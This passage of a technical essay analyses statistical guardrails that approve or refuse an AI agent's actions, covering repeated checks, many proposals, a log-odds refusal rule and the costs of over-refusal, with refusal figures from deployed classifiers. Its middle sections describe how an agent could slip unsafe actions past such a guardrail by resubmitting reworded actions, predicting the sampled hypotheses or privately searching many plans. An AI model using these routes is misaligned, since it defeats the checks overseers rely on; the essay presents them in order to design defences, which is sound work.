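With a single check after 100 draws, Gaffke's bound allows this action if at most four draws are dangerous, which happens 2.4% of the time. If the guardrail checks after every draw, it can allow the action much earlier. The table gives the earliest draw at which it can do so for each number of dangerous draws.

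| Draws so far | Most dangerous draws with which the action passes | Chance of passing at this check alone | Chance of having passed by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| 76 | 3 | 4.7% | 10.3% |
| 89 | 4 | 5.0% | 11.5% |

Each check has an error rate of at most 5%, yet the action passes within 100 draws 11.5% of the time. The guardrail stops as soon as a sample looks safe, so later draws cannot correct a lucky start. When a sample looks dangerous, the guardrail keeps drawing, and the action has another chance to pass by luck.

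Medical researchers ran into this problem when they analysed clinical trials before they had finished. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that researchers had done this in 33 of them, while most trials had no rule for when to stop. If two treatments are equally good and researchers repeatedly test for a difference at the 5% level, they wrongly find one 8% of the time with two tests, 19% with ten and 37% with 100.

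With no limit on the number of tests, the error rate reaches 100%, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015) also notes for experiments on websites. A sampling budget keeps the rate below 100%, but repeated testing still raises it. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulates surveys in which researchers check the results after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while tests designed for repeated checking kept the false positive rate below 5%.

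### Two repairs

One solution is to divide the error rate δ among the checks. If the k-th check uses an error rate of δ/(k(k+1)), the first uses δ/2, the second δ/6 and the third δ/12. Since 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the first K checks use δ(1 − 1/(K+1)) in total. The probability that any bound fails is at most this total, which stays below δ however many checks there are.

In the running example, the first check, made after 100 draws, now has an error rate of 0.025. Hoeffding's bound rises from 0.0089 to 0.0094, and the guardrail still allows the safe deletion. By the tenth check the margin is 60% wider than for a single check with the same number of draws, and by the hundredth it is about twice as wide. Checking after every draw is therefore wasteful, and Gaffke's bound could then allow the borderline action above only after 120 harmless draws in a row, instead of 29. A better plan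 is to double the total number of draws from one check to the next, so that ten checks take the guardrail from 100 draws to 51,200.

The designer can also divide δ among the checks in other ways. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* checks after every observation and gives the n-th check 6δ/(π²n²), so the shares add up to δ over an unlimited number of checks. If the designer fixes the number of checks at ten, each can get δ/10, which makes Hoeffding's margin 33% wider than for a single check at δ = 0.05.

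Pocock's tables allow a level of 1.06% at each of ten checks instead of 0.5%. Successive checks share most of their data and tend to err together, so adding their error rates overstates the total. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data*, credit McPherson with publishing nearly the same figure four years earlier. But these levels assume normally distributed results, so they are a poor guide when harm is rare.

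The other solution is a confidence sequence, a bound that, with probability at least 1 − δ, is at or above μ after every draw. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) contrasts this with an ordinary confidence interval, which requires the sample size or stopping time to be fixed before anyone sees the data.

Although the guardrail acts only once, its bound must be valid at all times to be valid under every stopping rule. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the two requirements are equivalent. If the bound fell below μ at some point with probability greater than δ, a rule that stopped at the first such point would have an error rate above δ.

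Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a simple formula for the margin. Rescaled for weighted harm between 0 and b, and with only the upper side used, it is

0.85b √( [ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(5.2/δ)] / n ).

The term ln ln(2n) accounts for the unlimited number of checks and grows extremely slowly. In the example, the margin is 0.0076 with 100 draws and 0.0025 with 1,000, about 1.6 times the Hoeffding margin. In a typical sample, the guardrail can allow the safe deletion after about 164 draws, compared with 67 for a single Hoeffding check. Howard and colleagues also compute a tighter bound numerically, which stays less than twice as wide as the normal approximation over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

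The betting bounds described earlier already hold at all times. With a trusted ceiling and a well-chosen bet, they allow the safe deletion after about 42 draws in a typical sample, so they are the natural choice for this procedure.

If the prior is right, a Bayesian credible bound needs no correction for when the guardrail stops drawing, because the posterior depends only on the prior and the draws. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) contrasts Bayesian testing with ordinary significance tests on this point. But the bound does not limit the chance of passing each dangerous action separately. With a uniform prior on the share of dangerous draws, the borderline action would pass slightly more often than in the table.

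### Choosing among candidates

An agent can also get an unsafe action past the guardrail by chance if it proposes many. Suppose it proposes 20 unsafe actions, and the guardrail wrongly allows each with probability 0.05. If the errors are independent, the guardrail allows at least one with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Dividing δ by 20 brings this probability back to at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent. Hoeffding's margin depends on √ln(1/δ), so it widens by only about 41%. Keeping the original margin takes twice as many draws for each action. Even with 1,000 candidates, the margin is 82% wider than for one.

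The correction is useful even when the original bound is more cautious than necessary. With 100 draws, Gaffke's bound allows the deletion with a μ of 0.012 only 0.8% of the time. But if the agent proposes 20 such deletions, at least one passes about 15% of the time. With an error rate of 0.05/20 for each deletion, a deletion passes only if at most one draw is dangerous, and the chance that any of the 20 passes falls to about 0.6%.

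The number of actions an agent will propose is often unknown in advance. The guardrail can then give the j-th proposal an error rate of δ/(j(j+1)), and split that rate across the checks if it checks each proposal more than once. If the agent rewords a refused action and proposes it again, that must count as a new proposal, because otherwise the agent could resubmit one unsafe action until it passed. If the guardrail detects the repetition, it can let the earlier refusal stand.

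*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem in business decisions. If people estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate, they should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is because picking the highest estimate favours options that were overestimated as well as options that are good.

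The curse is worst when the options are hard to tell apart. For three equally good options, Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* that paper gives an expected disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. This falls to 0.54 (not 0.22, as first published) if the options' true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 if they are three apart.

For a guardrail, the corresponding choice is the action with the lowest estimated harm. If 20 deletions each have a μ of 0.012 and each is estimated from 100 draws, the estimates average 0.012, but the lowest averages about 0.0058, well below the threshold. This resembles the winner's curse in contract bidding, where the company with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs.

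The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that an optimizer's decisions are not necessarily bad, but its estimates of the results are too optimistic. If someone must pick one of 20 equally uncertain options, the one with the best estimate is still a sensible choice. A guardrail can refuse all 20, so underestimating the probability of harm can lead it to approve an action it should have refused.

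Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment that moves each estimate toward what one expected beforehand, and moves noisier estimates further. If the prior is right, the adjusted estimate for the chosen option is correct on average, even though the option was chosen for its estimate. An agent that learns which actions' harm the guardrail underestimates will make that prior wrong. Dividing δ still works in that case, because it works for any mix of actions.

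### Drawing hypotheses after the proposal

Dividing δ by the number of proposals is enough only if the agent cannot know which hypotheses the guardrail will draw, because the guarantee treats the action as fixed and the draws as random. If the guardrail reuses the same sample, or the agent can predict it, the action may depend on the draws and the guarantee may not hold.

Suppose the guardrail keeps a list of 100 hypotheses drawn from the posterior, ten of them dangerous, and uses it to judge the deletion, whose μ is 0.012. An agent that knows the list could change its plan to spare only the records those ten hypotheses concern. The deletion would then be harmless under all 100 hypotheses, and the upper bound would be 0.0035. But if the posterior contains thousands of similar dangerous hypotheses, μ would still be almost 0.012.

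An agent might privately consider a million plans and submit one that exploits the guardrail's sampling error. Counting proposals would not reveal this search, so the designer would have to divide δ by the number of plans the agent could have considered. If the guardrail instead draws new hypotheses after each proposal, and keeps its random numbers secret until then, private searching does not help the agent exploit the sampling error, and the designer only has to count submitted actions.

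Fresh draws don't stop an agent from exploiting errors in a neural network's estimates of π and h, because those errors are the same on every draw.

### The guardrail rule of 2026

The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues compares the harm from giving an answer with the harm from withholding it. The designer specifies a harmful event H, and the predictor estimates p₁, the probability of H if the system releases the answer, and p₀, the probability of H if it abstains. Both are interventional probabilities, meaning they describe what would happen if the system took that action, not what usually happens when systems take it.

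Definition 5.9 of the paper measures the increase in log-odds,

ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)),

and replaces a negative result with zero. Under Definition 5.11, the system withholds the answer if the increase is at least a threshold, written t here, which the designer sets low to allow for estimation error.

In the running example, suppose leaving the records alone has a harm probability of 0.001. Limiting the harm probability of deleting them to 0.01 then corresponds to a t of 2.31, or about a tenfold increase in the odds. The safe deletion, with a harm probability of 0.004, increases the log-odds by 1.39, so it passes. The deletion with a μ of 0.012 increases them by 2.50, so the guardrail refuses it.

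The same t gives very different limits when the harm from abstaining changes.

| Harm probability if the system abstains | Limit on harm probability if it acts | Largest added probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

The log-odds rule allows a larger increase in the probability of harm when harm is already fairly likely than when it is very unlikely. In the third row, it allows an action that adds almost 30 percentage points. The rule therefore suits rare catastrophes better than everyday harms. A designer who cares about expected loss would limit the difference p₁ − p₀ instead.

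If abstaining is harmless, the log-odds of harm from abstaining are minus infinity, and any risk from acting counts as an infinite increase. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by replacing any probability below a small number ε with ε. With an ε of one in a million and a t of 2.31, the limit on the probability of harm from acting is then about one in 100,000. The choice of ε therefore matters as much as the choice of t when abstaining is harmless.

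### The margin for estimation error

Claim 4.18 of the same paper allows for errors in the predictor. Suppose its estimate is within m of the exact posterior probability for all but a fraction β of questions. If an estimate lies inside an interval and at least m from either end, the exact probability also lies in the interval, unless the error exceeds m. A guardrail with a limit of C should therefore allow an action only if the estimate is below C − m. If C is 0.01 and m is 0.003, an estimate of 0.004 passes and one of 0.008 does not.

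The argument is correct but provides less protection than an upper confidence bound for each action. β is a fraction of the questions that arise in use, and an agent can change which questions arise. The errors may also be concentrated among the approvals. If β is 1% and the guardrail allows only a tenth of proposed actions, up to 10% of those allowed could have errors larger than m. Wang and colleagues account for this in their guarantee by dividing the failure probability of their bounds by the share of cases in which the system acts.

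An error in p₀ also affects the log-odds rule. Suppose the estimates are 0.004 for acting and 0.001 for abstaining, and each may be wrong by 0.0005. In the worst case the true values are 0.0045 and 0.0005, and the increase in log-odds is 2.20 instead of 1.39. The designer must lower t by about 0.81 to allow for this. If each estimate may be wrong by 0.001, the true value for abstaining could be zero, and without the limit ε no finite reduction in t would be enough.

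The three-way procedure can supply the margin for sampling error. It would use an upper bound for acting and a lower bound for abstaining, each with an error rate of δ/2, and draw more hypotheses if the resulting increase in harm probability was still above t. The design allows this because its predictor can average over a small set of sampled explanations. Bengio and colleagues propose a broader approach as future work, in which a separate estimator of the predictor's error would let the threshold adapt to each decision.

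Their main safety theorem does not address these errors because it concerns predictors that underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. LawZero, the nonprofit that developed the design, acknowledges in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), that the argument does not cover "one-off honest mistakes". A sample that happens to miss a danger is one such mistake.

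As with the exploding bandit, limiting the risk from each answer does not limit the total risk. Two answers that each raise the odds of harm nearly tenfold might together raise them nearly a hundredfold. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the system's whole period of use, and suggest dividing it among a known number of answers or keeping a running account of the risk. Either method requires knowing how the individual increases combine, which the paper leaves open.

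### When refusing is not safe

The procedure refuses when it runs out of draws, which makes sense only if refusing is the safer mistake. Remark 5.10 of the 2026 paper says the rule is meant for settings where withholding an answer leads to inaction and inaction is the conservative choice. If abstaining carries risk, the threshold "requires separate analysis", and an agent needs a cautious default action.

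Suppose the disk holding the database is almost full. If nobody deletes the old records tonight, there is a 0.03 probability that the system will fail and destroy something people need. The more dangerous deletion has a harm probability of 0.012. A guardrail with a fixed limit of 0.01 would refuse it, raising the probability of harm from 0.012 to 0.03. The log-odds rule would allow it because acting lowers the risk, so the increase counts as zero.

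The comparison with abstaining solves only part of the problem. H may describe only the harm from acting, in which case the calculation omits the harm from refusing. The paper's advice to abstain when uncertainty is large again assumes that abstaining is safe.

The expected-loss argument gives a more general rule. Let μ₁ be the average harm probability if the system acts and μ₀ the one if it refuses. If the harm costs L in either case and refusal has a further cost K, acting is at least as good when

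μ₁ ≤ μ₀ + K/L.

K/L is the old threshold C, so the limit in this case is 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04, and the guardrail should allow the deletion. If the harm from acting has size L₁ and the harm from refusing has a different size L₀, the condition becomes μ₁L₁ ≤ μ₀L₀ + K.

With noisy estimates, the guardrail could act only if the upper bound on μ₁ is at most C plus the lower bound on μ₀. This rule still favours refusal, because uncertainty about either number makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose the bounds put μ₁ between 0.004 and 0.025 and μ₀ between 0.005 and 0.06. The rule refuses because 0.025 exceeds 0.015, which is C plus the lower bound on μ₀. A rule that acted unless refusing was clearly better would act on the same figures. If neither option should be the default, the guardrail can compare the expected losses or choose the option whose worst loss within the bounds is smaller. Comparing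 worst losses favours acting in this example.

The guardrail can reduce noise by evaluating both options on the same hypotheses. For each draw, it computes the harm probability from acting minus that from refusing, then averages the weighted differences. A hypothesis under which the database will fail either way contributes little to the average, however large its weight. The bounds from earlier sections still apply, but the range of possible values now runs from the most negative to the most positive weighted difference.

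A third option may be better than acting or refusing, such as copying the records to another disk before deleting them. It would need its own harm estimate, and choosing the best of three estimates brings back the optimizer's curse. The disk also continues to fill during sampling, so the sampling budget must leave enough time to act. The designer should decide in advance what happens when that budget runs out.

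## What cautious thresholds cost in refused safe actions

A guardrail that refuses everything never approves a dangerous action, so a low error rate alone does not make a guardrail useful. The drawback of caution is over-refusal, which means refusing actions whose true harm probability is below the threshold C. The exploding-bandit experiment by Bengio and colleagues showed that over-refusal can become extreme.

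With a margin m, the guardrail allows an action only if its estimate is at most C − m. The estimates are centred on μ, so an action with μ equal to C − m passes about half the time. If μ lies between C − m and C, the guardrail usually refuses the action even though it is safe. With 100 draws and a ceiling of 0.04, Hoeffding's margin is 0.0049. If C is 0.01, this band runs from 0.0051 to 0.01, which is about half of the safe range. With 10,000 draws, the band starts at 0.0095.

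Actions below the band can also fail the test because of an unlucky sample. The safe deletion in the running example, with a μ of 0.004, passes Hoeffding's test with 100 draws if at most 12 of them are dangerous, but about one sample in five contains more than 12.

### How many draws a safe action needs

Let β be the highest acceptable probability of refusing a particular safe action. Hoeffding's inequality works in both directions, so the estimate exceeds μ by more than b√(ln(1/β)/(2n)) with probability at most β. The guardrail adds its own margin of b√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The action therefore passes with probability at least 1 − β if both margins fit into the gap between μ and C:

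b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) + b √( ln(1/β) / (2n) ) ≤ C − μ.

Solving for the number of draws gives

n = b² ( √ln(1/δ) + √ln(1/β) )² / ( 2(C − μ)² ).

The table uses a C of 0.01 and a β of 0.1.

| Average harm probability, μ | Ceiling, b | Draws at δ = 0.05 | Draws at δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.04 | 235 | 382 |
| 0.007 | 0.04 | 938 | 1,528 |
| 0.009 | 0.04 | about 8,400 | about 13,700 |
| 0.004 | 1 | about 147,000 | about 239,000 |

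Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 cuts the permitted risk of a wrong approval by a factor of 50 but requires only 63% more draws. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the number of draws needed from 235 to 334.

An action near the threshold needs many more draws because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. Moving μ from 0.004 to 0.009 makes the gap six times smaller and the number of draws 36 times larger. The table understates the draws needed for the second action because it gives both actions the same ceiling. If the sampler drew dangerous hypotheses 10% of the time, their weighted harm would be 0.09, and the action would need about 42,700 draws.

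The number of draws needed also grows with the square of the ceiling, so raising the ceiling from 0.04 to 1 multiplies the draws by 625. The increase is far smaller for methods that adapt to the variance.

The formula gives a sufficient number of draws, but fewer may be enough. With 235 draws, the guardrail refuses the safe deletion less than 0.1% of the time. About 120 draws are enough to bring the refusal rate down to 10%. With 67 draws, which were enough for a typical sample earlier, the guardrail allows the deletion only about half the time.

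### The price of a wrong refusal

Whether the extra draws are worthwhile depends on how much is lost by refusing a safe action. In 1970, C. K. Chow showed that a classifier should abstain whenever its probability of error is above R/A, where R is the loss from abstaining, A is the loss from an error, and a correct answer has no loss.

For a guardrail, the error is allowing an action with μ above C, and refusing corresponds to abstaining. If a wrong approval is 20 times as bad as a refusal, the guardrail should allow an action only when the probability that μ is above C is at most 5%, the same limit as in the 95% quantile rule.

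Under this rule, about 19 out of 20 actions that the guardrail only just refuses are safe. Refusing them is still correct given how heavily the rule weighs harm against refusing a safe action. A large number of refused safe actions therefore does not prove that a guardrail is too cautious.

A guardrail that can send actions to a human reviewer should use different thresholds from one that can only allow or refuse. Suppose the loss is 19 for a wrong approval, 1 for a wrong refusal, 0.2 for a review, and zero for a correct decision. The guardrail should then allow an action if the probability that it is unsafe is at most about 1%, refuse it if that probability is at least 80%, and send it to the reviewer otherwise. Without a reviewer, it would allow actions up to 5% and refuse the rest. When the loss from review is this small, review keeps many safe actions from being refused, but the guardrail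 also sends the reviewer some actions that it would otherwise have allowed.

Chow's rule charges the same price for every refusal. The expected-loss argument gives a finer measure. If the harm costs L and a refusal costs K, with C = K/L, then refusing a safe action loses

K − μL = L(C − μ)

on average. For the deletion with a μ of 0.004, this is 60% of K, because the refusal also avoids a small risk. For an action with a μ of 0.009, it is only 10% of K.

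Approving the second action therefore brings a sixth of the benefit and takes 36 times as many draws, so the benefit per draw is 216 times smaller. If computation is limited, the guardrail should give up first on actions just below the threshold.

### How many refusals hit safe actions

The share of refusals that block safe actions depends on how often the agent proposes unsafe ones. The next table shows this share, assuming the guardrail refuses 95% of unsafe actions.

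| Share of proposals that are unsafe | Guardrail refuses 10% of safe actions | Refuses 1% | Refuses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | 91% | 51% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% | 51% |

If one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, a guardrail that wrongly refuses only 1% of safe actions is still wrong in 91% of its refusals. A person who reviews those refusals will see mostly harmless actions and may start approving them without much thought.

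The value of extra caution also depends on the base rate of unsafe actions. Suppose a wider margin halves the share of unsafe actions that pass, from 5% to 2.5%, but doubles the share of safe actions refused, from 1% to 2%. If 10% of proposals are unsafe, the change causes 3.6 extra wrong refusals for each unsafe approval it prevents. If 0.1% are unsafe, it causes about 400. The wider margin is justified in the second case only if a wrong approval is at least 400 times as bad as a wrong refusal, which is plausible for a catastrophe but not for a lost database record.

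### Over-refusal in deployed guardrails

Several companies and outside testers have published refusal rates for AI guardrails, but none of these guardrails computes the bounds described here. Instead, classifiers trained to recognise harmful content score each request or answer, and the guardrail blocks it if the score is too high. Designers can set a cautious cut-off, but it has no associated error rate δ. False positives in these tests also differ from over-refusal as defined above, because the testers label a request as benign from its content instead of calculating μ.

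*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tests classifiers trained from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. They wrongly blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which are much harder. At the same robustness to attack, larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes. The paper therefore attributes the mistakes mainly to the classifiers' limited grasp of chemistry. Similarly, a more accurate harm estimate lets a guardrail approve more safe actions at the same risk.

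The follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), sets its classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots, and then compares how often attacks get through. An upper confidence bound instead fixes the rate of wrong approvals, and the refusal rate depends on the draws. The 0.1% is a chosen setting rather than a result, and it includes any justified refusals.

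Models refuse some requests even without a separate classifier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests on sensitive but benign requests and on harmful ones, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic ran each model both without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and with the one used on its claude.ai website. It left out the additional classifiers and monitoring it uses in production.

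| Model | Helped with harmful requests, no system prompt | Helped, claude.ai | Refused benign requests, no system prompt | Refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

For Fable 5.1, the system prompt reduced harmful answers by a factor of about 11 and raised refusals of benign requests by a third of a percentage point. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and the test rates applied to all traffic, the prompt would cause about 70 extra wrong refusals for each harmful answer it prevented. The real number is probably lower, because the benign test requests were deliberately sensitive and most ordinary requests are not. The grading was also strict, counting as harmful some replies that discouraged drug use but included practical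 details.

### Sending requests to a weaker model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The figure includes justified interventions as well as mistakes, and a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and each was equally likely to trigger a classifier, a 5% rate per session would mean about 0.26% per request.

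Rates were much higher in some subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. It published one set of scores that included the weaker model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. A refused question could earn credit only in the first set, if the weaker model gave a useful answer.

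Such rates can change quickly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tests Fable 5 on harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with Opus 4.8 as the control. It describes its results as a snapshot because the classifier can be retuned without changing the model. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, a journalist was switched to the weaker model for asking what protein is, but got a normal answer shortly afterward.

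*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks although it knows they are probably benign. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it can include ordinary debugging. Its purpose is similar to that of the margin m, but it also makes attacks harder, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only low-risk material. In a related post on cybersecurity, Anthropic acknowledges blocking "a large fraction" of low-risk requests that are useful mainly for defence.

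Anthropic has since tightened some safeguards and loosened others. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding work. In August 2026, the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in testing.

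The 85% reduction may come partly from a narrower definition of what to block and partly from a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from safe ones. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement doesn't give the rate of harmful requests missed, so readers can't tell how much of the reduction came without extra risk.

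A wrong refusal can also cost the user money. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any output in only three categories: biology, copying attempts, and the development of advanced language models. These are the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest.

### Fewer refusals at the same risk

Using a tighter upper confidence bound is the simplest way for a guardrail to reduce over-refusal without raising C or δ. With 100 draws, the guardrail refuses the safe deletion in about 20% of samples if it uses Hoeffding's bound, but in 1% if it uses Gaffke's, which has an equally strict guarantee. With Gaffke's bound, the guardrail needs 55 draws to approve the deletion 90% of the time.

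A better sampler also helps. If it drew dangerous hypotheses 20% of the time instead of 10%, the ceiling would fall from 0.04 to 0.02, and Hoeffding's formula would require 59 draws instead of 235. At 50%, the ceiling would be 0.008, and the guardrail could allow the deletion without drawing anything, because μ cannot exceed the ceiling. The designer would need good grounds for believing a ceiling that low, since it is itself strong evidence of safety.

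If the guardrail can also draw from the posterior, it can guarantee a ceiling of 10 on the weights by drawing one hypothesis in ten from there, because the sampler then draws every hypothesis at least a tenth as often as the posterior would. With Hoeffding's formula, the guardrail would still need nearly 15 million draws to allow the safe deletion. With Gaffke's bound, it needs about 5,000 in a typical sample, and that many draws would almost certainly include the billing hypothesis as well.

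#### Control variates

A control variate is a second quantity, with a known average, that the guardrail computes on the same draws. If it is correlated with weighted harm, the guardrail can use its known average to cancel some of the sampling error.

For example, suppose the guardrail has used 100,000 draws and half of its error rate to find an upper bound of 0.0042 for a similar deletion. Suppose also that the two deletions' harm probabilities differ by at most 0.1 under every dangerous hypothesis and are equal under harmless ones. The weighted difference lies between −0.005 and 0.005, a range of 0.01 instead of 0.04. The guardrail uses the other half of its error rate to find an upper bound on the average difference, and adds that bound to 0.0042. If the two deletions are equally safe, about 18 new draws give the new one a 90% chance of approval.

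The saving depends on the assumed limit of 0.1. If the new deletion also removed records that the billing system reads, the two could differ by 1 under the billing hypothesis, and the bound would be invalid.

The weights can also serve as a control variate, because their average is exactly 1. In the original example, adding 0.0379 × (w − 1) to the weighted harm gives 0.004 on every draw, which removes all the sampling error. But like the bet on the weights described earlier, this correction treats missing hypotheses as evidence of safety. In a typical sample from the billing example, it lowers the estimate from 0.004 to about 0.0032, even though μ is 0.024.

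#### More draws near the threshold

The three-way procedure samples more only when the result is unclear, so it uses fewer draws on easy cases than on hard ones. Suppose 90% of proposed actions have a μ of 0.004 and the rest have a μ of 0.009, all with a ceiling of 0.04. Giving every action enough draws for the harder group would take about 8,400 draws each. If the guardrail instead checked after 263 draws and continued to about 9,500 only for actions that had not passed, with half of δ for each check, the average would be about 1,200.

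Some classifier systems save computation in a similar way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a system that first scores each input with a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity. Only inputs that score between two thresholds go to a language model that uses more computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that combining probes with separate classifiers improved robustness and reduced computation. The second stage in these systems is a different model, which may correct the first one's mistakes, whereas extra draws reduce only sampling error.

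#### A safer substitute

Refusing a safe action also does less harm if the guardrail can offer something useful in its place. Anthropic reports that the classifiers on Fable 5.1 trigger so consistently in tests of offensive cybersecurity that the model performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on them. A user whose legitimate request is blocked therefore still gets an answer and loses only the difference in capability between the two models.

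Whatever replaces a refused action can also carry risks. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its classifiers and fallbacks switched on in about 720 simulated investigations. Falling back to other models made behaviour slightly worse on several measures. The replacement models were less well aligned, though also less capable of giving dangerous help.

In the running example, the guardrail could move the records to an archive and delete them after 30 days if nobody had needed them. Suppose archiving has a harm probability of 0.0005 and keeps 90% of the benefit of immediate deletion. Choosing it then costs only a tenth as much as an outright refusal, so the comparison from the previous section gives a limit of

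0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0015.

The immediate deletion has a μ of 0.004, so the guardrail should archive the records instead. It would have allowed the deletion if the only alternative were to refuse. A good substitute can justify a stricter threshold and more refusals while reducing the overall loss.

*Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) describes a system that chooses among several types of chatbot reply to keep users from becoming emotionally dependent. A type qualifies if it can begin a sequence of replies that keeps the risk of harmful dependence within a set limit under every candidate model of the user. The system picks the qualifying type that leaves the most room for safe and useful conversation. The design assumes that a protective type of reply is always available, so a worst-case test can lead to a more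 careful reply instead of silence. Picano and Niyato tested the choice of replies on simulated users, and the guarantee for a real person depends on at least one of the candidate models describing that person well.
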